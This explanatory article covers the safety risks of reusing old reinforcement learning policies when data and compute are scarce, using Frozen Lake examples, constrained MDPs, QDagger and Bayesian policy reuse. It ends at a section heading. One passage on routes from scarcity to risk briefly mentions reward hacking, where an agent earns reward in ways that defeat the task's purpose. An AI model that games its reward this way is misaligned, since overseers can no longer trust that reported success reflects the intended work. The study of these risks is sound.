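# Safety risks of reusing prior policies when reinforcement learning agents have limited data and compute

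## What does it mean for a learning agent to reuse an old policy, and when is that unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Policy reuse means taking a policy learned on one task (the source task) and using it on another (the target task), whether unchanged, as a guide, or as the starting point for more training. Engineers reuse policies mainly because learning from scratch takes more data, computing power or time than they have. But a policy that avoided every danger in its source task may do harm in a target task where the dangers are different or in different places, and the retraining meant to correct the policy may also do harm. Researchers who work on safe policy reuse study when this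 happens, how to detect it and how to limit it.

### States, actions, rewards

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process, written $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

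The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a toy environment in the Gymnasium software library, is small enough to show every part of this. The agent has to cross a 4x4 grid of ice from the start (S) to the goal (G) without falling into a hole (H). The sixteen cells are the states, and the actions are left, down, right and up:

```
 0 S    1      2      3
 4      5 H    6      7 H
 8      9     10     11 H
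12 H   13     14     15 G
```

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. An episode, or attempt, ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 moves. By default the ice is slippery, so the agent has a one-third chance of moving in its chosen direction and a one-third chance of sliding to each side. With slipping switched off, one good policy goes down, down, right, down, right, right, through cells 4, 8, 9, 13 and 14. We call this the old policy.

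Agents do not simply add up rewards. They maximise the expected discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

Here $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the first state and action of an episode, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes played with policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. On the lake, only the goal gives a reward, so discounting is the only reason to prefer a short route to a long one.

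### Cost, and what "unsafe" means

Falling into a hole earns a reward of 0, the same as a step on solid ice. The agent learns to avoid holes only because a fall ends the episode before it can reach the goal. An agent that falls in on its third move therefore gets the same total reward as one that stays on the ice until time runs out without reaching the goal.

To tell the two apart, researchers add a second number, the cost $c(s, a)$, which counts safety violations. A policy then has both a reward return and a cost return. The task becomes a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises the reward return while keeping the cost return under a limit $d$.

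$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, c(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, c(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big] \le d$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Let the cost on the lake be 1 for entering a hole and 0 otherwise. An episode can contain at most one fall, so without discounting the expected cost is the probability of falling. A limit of $d = 0.05$ then allows a fall in one episode out of twenty on average.

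A penalty in the reward can also enforce a safety limit, at least on the task for which it was tuned. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, a common way to solve the constrained problem is to train on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on violations. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost $J_c(\pi)$ is above the limit $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below the limit: $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, with $\alpha$ a step size. The resulting $\lambda$ fits the dynamics, rewards and hazards of that task, so it may be too low to hold the limit on another. It is better to state the limit explicitly, because the limit is what people care about.

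A policy is unsafe on a task if it violates a constraint that someone has stated for that task. Low reward alone does not make it unsafe. An agent that pushes against the edge of the grid at cell 0 for 100 moves earns nothing but is safe. An agent that reaches the goal in 90 per cent of episodes and falls in the other 10 per cent earns a high reward but is unsafe if the limit on its rate of falling is 0.05. This deliberately narrow definition makes safety measurable, but it leaves out any harm that nobody specified.

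Constraints also differ in strictness. A limit on expected cost tolerates occasional violations, so it doesn't suit a robot arm whose motor can be ruined by a single excess of torque. That arm needs a constraint that holds at every step. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a stricter standard still for the frozen lake, labeling an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading into a hole on the next move. On slippery ice, this rules out stepping down from cell 4, since the agent may slide sideways into cell 5. A limit on expected cost might allow the same step.

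### What can change between source and target

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), four parts of the problem can vary from task to task: the transitions, the reward, the costs and the limits on those costs. For most purposes, the last two belong together, which leaves three kinds of change.

When the dynamics change, the same action has different results. In one test environment, a simulated running robot loses a leg but keeps its speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. On the lake, turning on slipping is enough to change the dynamics. A move down from cell 4 now succeeds one time in three, bumps against the edge one time in three and ends in the hole at cell 5 one time in three. The old policy keeps trying to move down until it leaves the cell, so half of its visits to cell 4 end in the hole, even though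 the policy and the positions of the holes are unchanged.

When the reward changes, an agent that reuses its old policy pursues the wrong goal. If the goal moves to cell 3, the old policy still walks safely to cell 15 and earns nothing. This causes no violation, although on a lake with more holes, trying to reach the new goal could well cause one. Sometimes designers make the rewards differ on purpose. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a driving policy first learns basic driving and exploration in a simpler environment, without any of the target task's rewards, and then helps a second agent learn the real task.

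New hazards or limits are the most direct threat, because they can make a policy unsafe even when its behaviour hasn't changed. For example, a hole may open where there was ice, or an operator may tighten the limit $d$ from 0.05 to 0.01, which a policy that falls in 3 per cent of episodes no longer meets.

Real changes tend to mix these. Moving a hole on the frozen lake changes both the cost of entering a cell and the transitions, because a fall ends the episode. Source and target can also differ in the available actions, the starting positions and the permitted length of an episode, among other things (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

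### Forms of reuse

How much an agent can learn about such changes depends on how much experience it gets on the target task. Zhu and colleagues sort transfer methods into three groups by how much of this experience they need. Zero-shot methods need no training interactions with the target task, few-shot methods need a handful, and the third group needs more than that but fewer than learning from scratch. A finer ordering is possible but only approximate, because the same technique can need few interactions on one task and many on another.

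Zero-shot reuse runs the old policy unchanged. *SPiDR* (2025) defines the safety problem for robots as learning a policy $\pi$ entirely in a simulator such that $C_{p^*}(\pi) \le d$, where $p^*$ is the dynamics of the real machine and $C_{p^*}(\pi)$ is the expected cost under them. By definition, the agent has no data from the real machine beforehand, so an accident may be the first evidence that the simulator was wrong.

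To choose well from a policy library, a stored set of old policies, an agent needs to estimate how much reward each policy would get on the target task. In the early method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent has to keep updating these estimates as it learns. If it does so by running the old policies on the target task, a bad one could do damage in any trial.

In guidance, the agent learns a new policy and uses the old one only to steer its exploration. In the driving study above, the old policy acts as a teacher and intervenes in the new policy's actions.

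Fine-tuning starts training on the target task with the old policy's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) instead of the usual random policy. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains that, in the closely related case of value functions (estimates of how much reward each action will lead to), starting from source-task parameters biases what the agent explores and which actions it picks. Training then changes the parameters, and with them the behaviour that made the old policy useful.

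Distillation trains a new network (the student) to give the same action probabilities as one or more old policies (the teachers). Its place in the ordering is the least fixed, because it needs no target data if the training examples are recordings of the teacher on the source task, but it is often combined with ordinary learning on the target. One variant in the survey by Zhu and colleagues gives the student an extra reward for matching the teacher and gradually withdraws it, so that the student ends up independent.

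Finally, an agent can adapt by consulting stored experience while its parameters stay fixed. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) train one network on many tasks and then let it act on a new one through a policy $\pi(a \mid s, H)$, where $H$ is the growing record of its actions on the new task and the resulting rewards and costs. This avoids the computation of parameter updates, which a deployed machine may be unable to perform, but it takes several episodes of target data, so it is not the method that saves the most data. Here too, this limit is an assumption of the setting.

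*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) argues that claims of generalisation often leave unclear whether the policy succeeded unchanged, with extra context, after fine-tuning or after retraining. The distinction matters for safety because a policy that is safe after fine-tuning may have been dangerous when it was first reused.

### Three failures on the lake

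Suppose that after training the hole at cell 5 freezes over and a new one opens at cell 9. Slipping is off, to keep things simple, and the agent has little experience of the new lake:

```
 0 S    1      2      3
 4      5      6      7 H
 8      9 H   10     11 H
12 H   13     14     15 G
```

If the agent runs the old policy unchanged, it goes down, down, right, and into the new hole in every episode. The policy's expected cost rises from 0 on the old lake to 1 on this one, the highest possible. When Anisimov and colleagues moved the holes on a lake of the same size, their old policy never reached the goal in any of ten runs, though they do not report how many of those attempts ended in a fall.

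So the engineer fine-tunes the old policy on the new lake, which has three shortest routes to the goal, each six moves long. Two of them cross cell 5, which was a hole in the old lake and is now solid ice. If the old lake comes back, an agent that follows either of those routes will fall into the hole. The third route, through cells 1, 2, 6, 10 and 14, is safe on both lakes, but all three earn the same return at zero cost on the new lake, so which one the agent learns is a matter of luck. Losing earlier behaviour through training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. In the same experiment, plain fine-tuning solved the new lake every time but left on average only 10 per cent of old-lake episodes safe.

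Forgetting the old lake is a failure only if the agent must work there again. For an agent that must work on both lakes, Coursey and colleagues define the problem so that the current policy has to respect the cost limits of every earlier task as well as those of the present one.

The remaining failure happens during learning. An agent that moves at random on the new lake reaches the goal in about 1.5 per cent of episodes and falls in practically all the others, so it can expect more than sixty falls before its first reward. Starting from the old policy does not help by itself, since that policy drops into cell 9 on the third move until some exploratory step takes it elsewhere. The final policy may be flawless. Moeini and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold during adaptation too. Writing $G_c(\tau_k)$ for the total cost of the $k$-th episode on the new task and $\delta$ for the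 limit, they demand

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Some research on safe learning uses a softer convention. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes it as summing the violations over all episodes, with an episode under the limit counting as a negative violation. With a limit of 0.05, sixty episodes of certain falling and 1,140 episodes without a fall therefore add up to zero violation. The hard convention doesn't allow this cancelling. The first algorithm to learn efficiently with no violations under that convention assumed that the agent already knew a safe baseline policy for the task. An old policy is the obvious candidate for the baseline, but on the changed lake it leads the agent into cell 9.

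## Why do limits on data, compute and time favour reuse?

An agent can learn to cross the frozen lake from scratch in minutes on a laptop, so an engineer who throws away an old lake policy loses almost nothing. On larger tasks, replacing a discarded policy can cost millions of dollars or take months of work.

### The price of starting from scratch

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, reached grandmaster level in 2019 after twelve agents had trained for 44 days, each on 32 specialised chips. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that repeating that training would cost about $3.2 million, not counting tuning or evaluation. Even a standard academic benchmark, which involves training an agent on more than 50 Atari video games with at least five runs of each, takes over 1,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip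 working for a day).

Large projects were already avoiding training from scratch, each with its own improvised method. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its program for the game Dota 2, for ten months while the code and the game environment kept changing. To avoid restarting after each change, the engineers used a process they called "surgery", in which they converted the trained network into a larger one with specially chosen starting parameter values and then continued training.

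Reinforcement learning for language models nearly always involves reuse, because it starts from a network that has already learned to predict text (pre-training). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, needed 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. That was 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the network it started from. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a smaller project with similar proportions, in which 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning followed about 25,000 GPU-hours in the main phase of text training.

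In other cases, the compute used for reinforcement learning is catching up with that used for pre-training. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company, which makes programming tools, used more compute to train its model after pre-training than was used to pre-train the base model. Developers who have used that much compute for reinforcement learning have good reason to reuse its results as well as the base model.

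Distillation is one way to reuse a prior policy. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a teacher took 1,800 and led to higher scores on all six tests. These figures leave out the GPU-hours used to train the teacher, so only a developer who already has one gets the full saving.

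A developer can also start from another company's model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the company Moonshot. Cursor is also training a successor from scratch with a partner, using ten times the total compute, though some of that increase must come from the successor's larger size. Starting from scratch also takes compute beyond the final training run. At the three AI companies that Epoch AI compared, final runs used a minority of the compute for research and development.

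Data is usually the scarcest input for robots. People often produce it by teleoperation, steering the robot through each task by remote control. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, cite a price of $117 for an hour of such data in China and $290 in North America for labour alone, and the work starts over with every new task. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that large studies use nearly 2,000 hours of teleoperation data. At those prices, that much data would cost between $230,000 and $580,000.

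Data is faster to collect in simulation. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a teleoperated demonstration took about 48 seconds of a person's time, while a computer generated a simulated one every 3.6 seconds. But a policy trained on simulated data is being reused when it runs on the real robot, so it carries all the risks of a changed task.

### Why a good start saves data

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience partly because an agent can learn little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that, for most of pre-training, a language model can gain about 3 bits of information from every token (a word or part of a word). When the reward only records success or failure, the model gains at most one bit from a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 or even a million tokens long. Both figures are upper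 limits, and rewarding partial success would raise the limit for reinforcement learning.

An episode yields a full bit of information only if the agent succeeds about half the time, because a predictable result carries little information. The agent that moves at random on the changed lake succeeds in about 1.5 per cent of episodes, so each episode yields 0.11 bits. An agent that starts from a policy with a 50 per cent success rate gets about nine times as much.

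An agent that fails every attempt at a task earns no reward to learn from. People at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts at a task before training on it is worthwhile. Wasting a task is expensive because each one typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build and, by one estimate, another $2,400 in compute to train on.

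### A student that overtook its teacher

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much training experience a new agent can save by reusing an old policy. Their teacher was a DQN, a standard agent that estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained on each of ten Atari games for 400 million frames (single video images), which took about seven days per run. The student was also a DQN and trained for only 10 million frames, one-fortieth as many, but it had access to the teacher's policy and a recording of the last million steps of the teacher's training.

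Their method, QDagger, starts by training the student on the recording, without any new play. The student then plays the game itself, and in the situations it reaches, the algorithm compares its action probabilities with the teacher's. This second phase matters because a weak student gets into positions that a strong teacher rarely visits, so the recording contains few examples of how to recover from them. Throughout, the algorithm minimises

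$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} - \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\, \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$, is the ordinary DQN error: the gap between the student's estimate for an action and the reward that followed plus the student's estimate of what comes next. The other term is smallest when the student's probabilities $\pi$ equal the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but imitation requires a minus.)

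The weight $\lambda_t$ controls how strongly the teacher influences the student. During play it is proportional to $1 - G/G_T$, where $G$ is the student's average return and $G_T$ the teacher's, so when the student reaches half the teacher's return, the weight is half its full value. After 6 million frames the weight drops to zero, and the student learns from reward alone. Agarwal and colleagues call this weaning, and without it the student would keep imitating the teacher's mistakes.

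On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a student that learned from scratch scored about 0.39 after 10 million frames. The QDagger student scored above 1 and beat the teacher in 75 per cent of runs. None of the five other methods compared did as well, and two of them lost much of their performance once the teacher's influence ended. The saving in compute was smaller than the saving in data. Playing 10 million frames took four to five hours and training on the recording took another six to seven, so the student needed about a fifteenth of the week it took to train the teacher.

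The same approach worked on a harder problem, steering simulated balloons through the stratosphere. The teacher had trained for 40 days on many machines, while each new agent had 10 to 12 hours on one cloud processor. No agent that started from scratch matched the teacher. With QDagger, one student matched it and another surpassed it, although fine-tuning the teacher worked even better.

Both experiments limited experience by fixing a budget, and neither repeated the comparison across a range of budgets. On Atari, the teacher and student played the same games under the same rules, and performance was measured only by score. The results explain why engineers reuse policies, but they don't show whether the reused behaviour is safe. In a further test, two teachers with similar scores but different training histories produced students with different scores, which suggests that a student takes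 on more from its teacher than a level of skill. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reuse could carry forward "undesirable traits" from earlier systems. Weaning removes the pressure to imitate the teacher but doesn't erase what the student has already learned.

### When theory promises a saving

How many episodes an old policy can save depends on how well its behaviour covers that of the best policy. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, make this precise for tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The aim is a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best algorithms that start from scratch need about

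$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes, against } \frac{H^3 S C^\star}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ with an old policy } \mu.$$

The number $C^\star$ measures coverage. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The cheaper result assumes that, for some optimal policy $\pi_\star$,

$$d_h^{\pi_\star}(s,a) \;\le\; C^\star \, d_h^{\mu}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } h, s \text{ and } a.$$

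The old policy must at least sometimes do everything the optimal policy does. If the two behave identically, $C^\star = 1$. Under these formulas, reuse helps when $C^\star$ is smaller than $A$, so it can cut the number of episodes by at most a factor of $A$.

On the original lake without slipping, the old policy is optimal, so $C^\star$ is 1 and, with four actions, the required number of episodes falls to a quarter. On the changed lake, where the hole has moved from cell 5 to cell 9, every route to the goal passes through cell 6, which the old policy never enters. For that cell the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is not, so no finite $C^\star$ is large enough. The algorithm that needs fewer episodes only runs the old policy and learns from the recorded data, so here every episode it collected would end with a fall into cell 9.

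Xie and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $H^3 S \min\{C^\star, A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the hardest tasks, so in general, combining the old policy with fresh exploration can't do substantially better than using whichever of the two needs fewer episodes. They find an exception when the old policy covers the early part of each episode well and a hybrid algorithm explores the rest.

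An engineer cannot calculate $C^\star$ beforehand, because that would require knowing the optimal policy for the target task. The engineer therefore needs data even to judge whether an old policy will help, or which policy to take from a library. The formulas also cover only the number of episodes, not what happens in them, so a method that needs far fewer episodes could still cause more accidents.

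### Keep learning or freeze?

Once a policy is in use, its operators can freeze it or let it keep learning, with each update starting from the previous version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should keep learning when it still receives a trustworthy reward and its surroundings are too complex for it to have found an optimal policy. They think most deployed agents meet these conditions, partly because data, computing power and time are limited. They assume these limits and do not examine the effect of varying them.

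Their main argument is that the world changes after training. The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and so do outside causes such as seasons and worn parts. People also revise the goals, and situations arise that training never included. In a small simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

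Their commercial examples include Cursor's code-completion system, which updates every couple of hours, and an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft began using in 2021 to match drivers with riders. Lyft's algorithm learned from the outcome of each match. Every match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. The algorithm brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened waits for riders. Before the full launch, Lyft checked safety and performance by alternating between policies in live operation.

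The argument for freezing a policy is that engineers can examine it at length, list the ways it fails and set bounds on its performance before release. If the policy changes afterwards, those results may no longer apply. Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies aren't safe either, since they degrade as the world changes or depend on people to step in.

That reply shows that freezing has risks, but not that continued learning has fewer. The gains at Lyft are in revenue and service, and are little evidence of how often a learning agent breaks a safety limit. Behdin and colleagues also advise operators to monitor safety constraints and keep a fallback policy ready, and a fallback is most useful if someone has tested it and not changed it since. They accept that a failing sensor can corrupt the reward an agent learns from. Continued learning looks most defensible where a team can test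 each update about as thoroughly as the original release, which is hard to do every two hours.

### Three routes from scarcity to risk

The limits on data, compute and time that make reuse attractive could also make it dangerous. This could plausibly happen in three ways, but these are hypotheses, and the cost and performance results above are not evidence for or against them.

An agent with little data from the target task may not notice that it differs from the earlier one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses grid worlds in which an agent can discover that the rules have changed only by running into the change. With only a few trials, an agent might not meet a new hazard until after it has been deployed.

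Brief fine-tuning might raise the reward in common situations but leave the reused policy's old behaviour intact in rare ones, including those where it does harm.

A team with too little time to test might rely on safety tests from the source task, or miss reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a single training environment for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

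## How does an agent choose which old policy to reuse, and what happens if it chooses badly?

An agent with a policy library has to find out which old policy suits the new task, with little data from that task. It can try the old policies while it learns a new one. If there is no time to learn, it can compare the returns it gets with those it recorded on earlier tasks. Either way, a bad choice can lead to negative transfer, where reuse leaves the agent worse off than learning the new task from scratch.

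### Mixing an old policy into exploration

Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studied tasks that share their states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. At every step their agent does one of three things: it follows an old policy, takes the action that its new policy currently rates best, or acts at random. The probability of following the old policy at step $h$ of an episode is

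$$\psi_h = \psi_1\, \upsilon^{\,h-1}, \quad \text{with } \psi_1 = 1 \text{ and } \upsilon = 0.95.$$

When the agent doesn't follow the old policy, it takes the new policy's best action with probability $1-\psi_h$ and a random action otherwise. Overall, it follows the old policy with probability $\psi_h$, follows the new one with probability $(1-\psi_h)^2$ and acts randomly with probability $\psi_h(1-\psi_h)$. The old policy always makes the first move. Its probability first drops below one half at step 15, when it is 49 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the new policy and 25 per cent for a random action. At step 50, the agent follows the new policy with probability 84 per cent.

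However the agent picks an action, it uses the result to improve the new policy with Q-learning, the method that underlies DQN. Q-learning lets the agent learn about one policy from the actions of another.

The decay restarts with every episode, so the old policy controls the opening moves however much the agent has learned. On the changed lake, the old policy's third move leads into the hole at cell 9. The chance that the agent follows the old policy for all three moves is $1 \times 0.95 \times 0.9025$, or about 86 per cent. At least that share of the episodes in which the agent reuses this policy would end in the hole, even after a thousand episodes.

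### Choosing by reuse gain

With several old policies, the agent also has to decide which one to mix in. Fernández and Veloso score each old policy $i$ by its reuse gain $W_i$, the average discounted return per episode while the agent learns with that policy's help. The new policy has a score as well, $W_0$, which is its average return when the agent follows it alone. Before each episode the agent picks policy $j$ with probability

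$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_{p=0}^{n} e^{\tau W_p}}.$$

This rule, a softmax, favours policies with higher scores, and the number $\tau$ sets how strongly. Fernández and Veloso start $\tau$ at 0, so that every policy is equally likely at first, and raise it by 0.05 per episode. Suppose one policy has a score of 0.2 and another 0.05. After 100 episodes, the agent is about twice as likely to pick the first policy as the second, and after 1,000 episodes about 1,800 times as likely. Raising $\tau$ slowly keeps the agent from dismissing a good policy after one unlucky episode, but it also gives a harmful policy many trials.

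The experiments tested the method on a simulated office floor of 24 by 21 cells, divided into rooms. A robot started each episode at a random position and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 moves. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, and the results are averages over ten runs. Discounting made later rewards worth less, so an agent that always took about 31 moves to reach the goal would have a gain of 0.2.

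Reusing an old policy whose goal was in the same room as the new goal raised the average gain above 0.15 within 100 episodes and to about 0.2 after 400. Two policies for very different goals kept the gain below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. Even an agent that learned from scratch and explored poorly, always taking the action it currently rated best, reached almost 0.1. All of these old policies were optimal for their own tasks, so how well a policy performed on its old task did not predict how much it would help with the new one.

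The softmax choice limited this damage. With a library of three dissimilar policies, the agent did about as well as that weak from-scratch learner, because it came to rely on its new policy. When the library also held one similar policy, the average gain passed 0.25 by the end. The learning curves show the gain at every point up to 2,000 episodes, but Fernández and Veloso did not test how the choice of method should change with the limited number of episodes available on the target task.

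They also let the agent build its own library, adding a new policy only when reusing the best stored policy earned less than a set fraction of what the new one earned. With that fraction set to a quarter, the agent kept about 14 policies over 50 tasks in an office of 15 rooms. Its average gain rose above 0.2, compared with about 0.12 when learning from scratch.

Nothing in the office could hurt the robot, since walls only blocked its movement. On a frozen lake, the reuse gain would be a poor guide to safety because it counts only reward, and the rule for adding policies to the library would be a poor guide too. The agent can tell a policy that lands it in the water from one that circles harmlessly on solid ice only if its designers make the choice of policy account for the harm of falling in, as risk-aware versions do.

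### Recognising the task from a few returns

Some tasks end before an agent could learn a new policy. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of a base station that sends a drone to look for poachers in a wildlife reserve, with time for only a few flights before the poachers leave. The paper's agent instead picks an existing policy from a library, runs it for a whole episode, observes the result and picks again.

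The agent needs records from earlier tasks to make the result informative. Rosman and colleagues group tasks into types, where two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same return on both. Before deployment, the agent runs every policy on sample tasks of every type and records how the returns vary, along with some signal $\sigma$ that it will be able to observe later. The signal can be the return or something more detailed, such as the states the agent passed through.

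On a new task, the agent keeps a belief $\beta$, a probability for each known type $k$. After running policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$ and observing $\sigma_t$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_t(k) = \frac{P(\sigma_t \mid k, \pi_t)\, \beta_{t-1}(k)}{\sum_{k'} P(\sigma_t \mid k', \pi_t)\, \beta_{t-1}(k')}$$

A type gains probability if it makes the observed signal likely. The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected return under the current belief. Better rules also account for what a trial might reveal. The method needs so few trials because one episode can change the agent's estimate of every policy in the library, including those it has never run on this task. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) applies the same framework to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

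In a simulation of the wildlife reserve with 68 possible locations and a policy for each, three of the six selection rules settled on a policy in about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every policy. A fourth rule was faster, and the other two had not settled after 50 episodes. Rosman and colleagues also varied the number of episodes allowed and the size of the library. Increasing either reduced the loss, so a larger library can partly make up for having fewer episodes on the target task. But a larger library takes more work beforehand, because the agent has to run every policy on every type of task.

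### A task of no known type

Rosman and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot golfer that has four clubs and cannot measure the distance to the hole. It has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, and after each shot it can tell only roughly how far the ball landed from the hole. The new hole is 179 yards away. The robot's first shot goes about 35 yards too far, which makes the 170-yard hole the most likely match among those it has practised on. By the third shot, the uncertainty in its belief is zero to four decimal places.

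The robot wrongly believes the hole is 170 yards away, when it is 179. But the best club for 170 yards sends the ball 180 yards on average, so it is also the best club for 179. The robot picks it from the second shot onwards. Over 100 random holes between 120 and 220 yards, the club the robot chose for its second shot brought the ball within 10 to 15 yards of the hole on average.

The false certainty arises because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list. If "none of these" is not on the list, it gets no probability, however badly the known types explain what the agent sees. This does no harm on the golf course, where nearby distances call for the same club, but it can be fatal on the lake.

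Suppose that an agent knows two types of lake, one with a hole at cell 5 and one with a hole at cell 9. Its library has the old policy, which passes through cell 9 and works on the first lake, and another policy, which passes through cell 5 and works on the second. The agent assumes a 1 per cent chance that either policy gives the opposite result to the one it expects. Now it meets a lake with both holes:

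```
 0 S    1      2      3
 4      5 H    6      7 H
 8      9 H   10     11 H
12 H   13     14     15 G
```

The agent starts with a belief of 50 per cent in each type, tries the old policy and falls into cell 9. Its belief in the cell-9 lake jumps to 99 per cent, so it switches to the other policy and falls into cell 5. This is equally strong evidence for the cell-5 lake, so its belief returns to exactly 50 per cent in each. The agent can repeat this cycle forever, falling in every episode, even though there is a safe route through cells 1, 2, 6, 10 and 14.

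The method's own measure of success would not reveal the problem. Rosman and colleagues measure regret, the return an agent loses by not choosing the best policy in the library. Here that policy also earns 0, so the regret is 0 in every episode. An operator would have to check something else, such as the probability that the known types together assign to the observed results. Two failures in a row had a probability of about 1 per cent under either type, so the operator would have good reason to stop and ask whether the lake is new.

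### When the old policy blocks learning

The methods so far keep the old policy separate, so an agent can stop using it. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because the new policy starts from the old one's parameters. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) show in *Reset & Distill* how badly fine-tuning can go, using a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World benchmark. They trained the arm with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, for 3 million steps on each task.

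Both algorithms learned a task named push-wall from scratch. When the arm had first learned another task, sweep-into, and then continued from those parameters, both failed completely at push-wall. The failure seems to depend on which task came before. Plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the same network then did much better on a third task, window-close, and four published remedies for plasticity loss still left performance on push-wall far below its from-scratch level.

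Ahn and colleagues ran 780 experiments in which an arm learned two tasks in a row. Negative transfer was frequent, and generally worse with PPO than with SAC. It also depended on the order of the tasks. With SAC, learning a pushing task first did little to impair learning of the second task, but learning was impaired when the pushing task came second. Sweeping tasks led to impaired learning in both positions. This makes it hard to predict from a task's name or apparent difficulty whether an old policy will help.

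They then trained the arm on sequences of eight tasks and compared its success rate on each new task with the rate when training from scratch. In randomly chosen sequences, fine-tuning lowered the rate by an average of 0.19 with SAC and 0.43 with PPO. In a sequence built from pairs of tasks already known to interfere, it lowered the rate by 0.50 with SAC and 0.62 with PPO. The random sequences are a better guide to what an engineer should expect, but they are also biased against reuse. Ahn and colleagues picked mostly tasks that an agent could learn from scratch within the 3 million steps, so an old policy had little chance to help an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't.

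In the Atari experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the teacher and student played the same game, which may be why reuse looked so much better there. The conference version of the robot study, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that methods designed to increase the benefit of earlier tasks did not solve the problem either. Ahn and colleagues also extended that version to Atari.

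### Starting again, and what it costs

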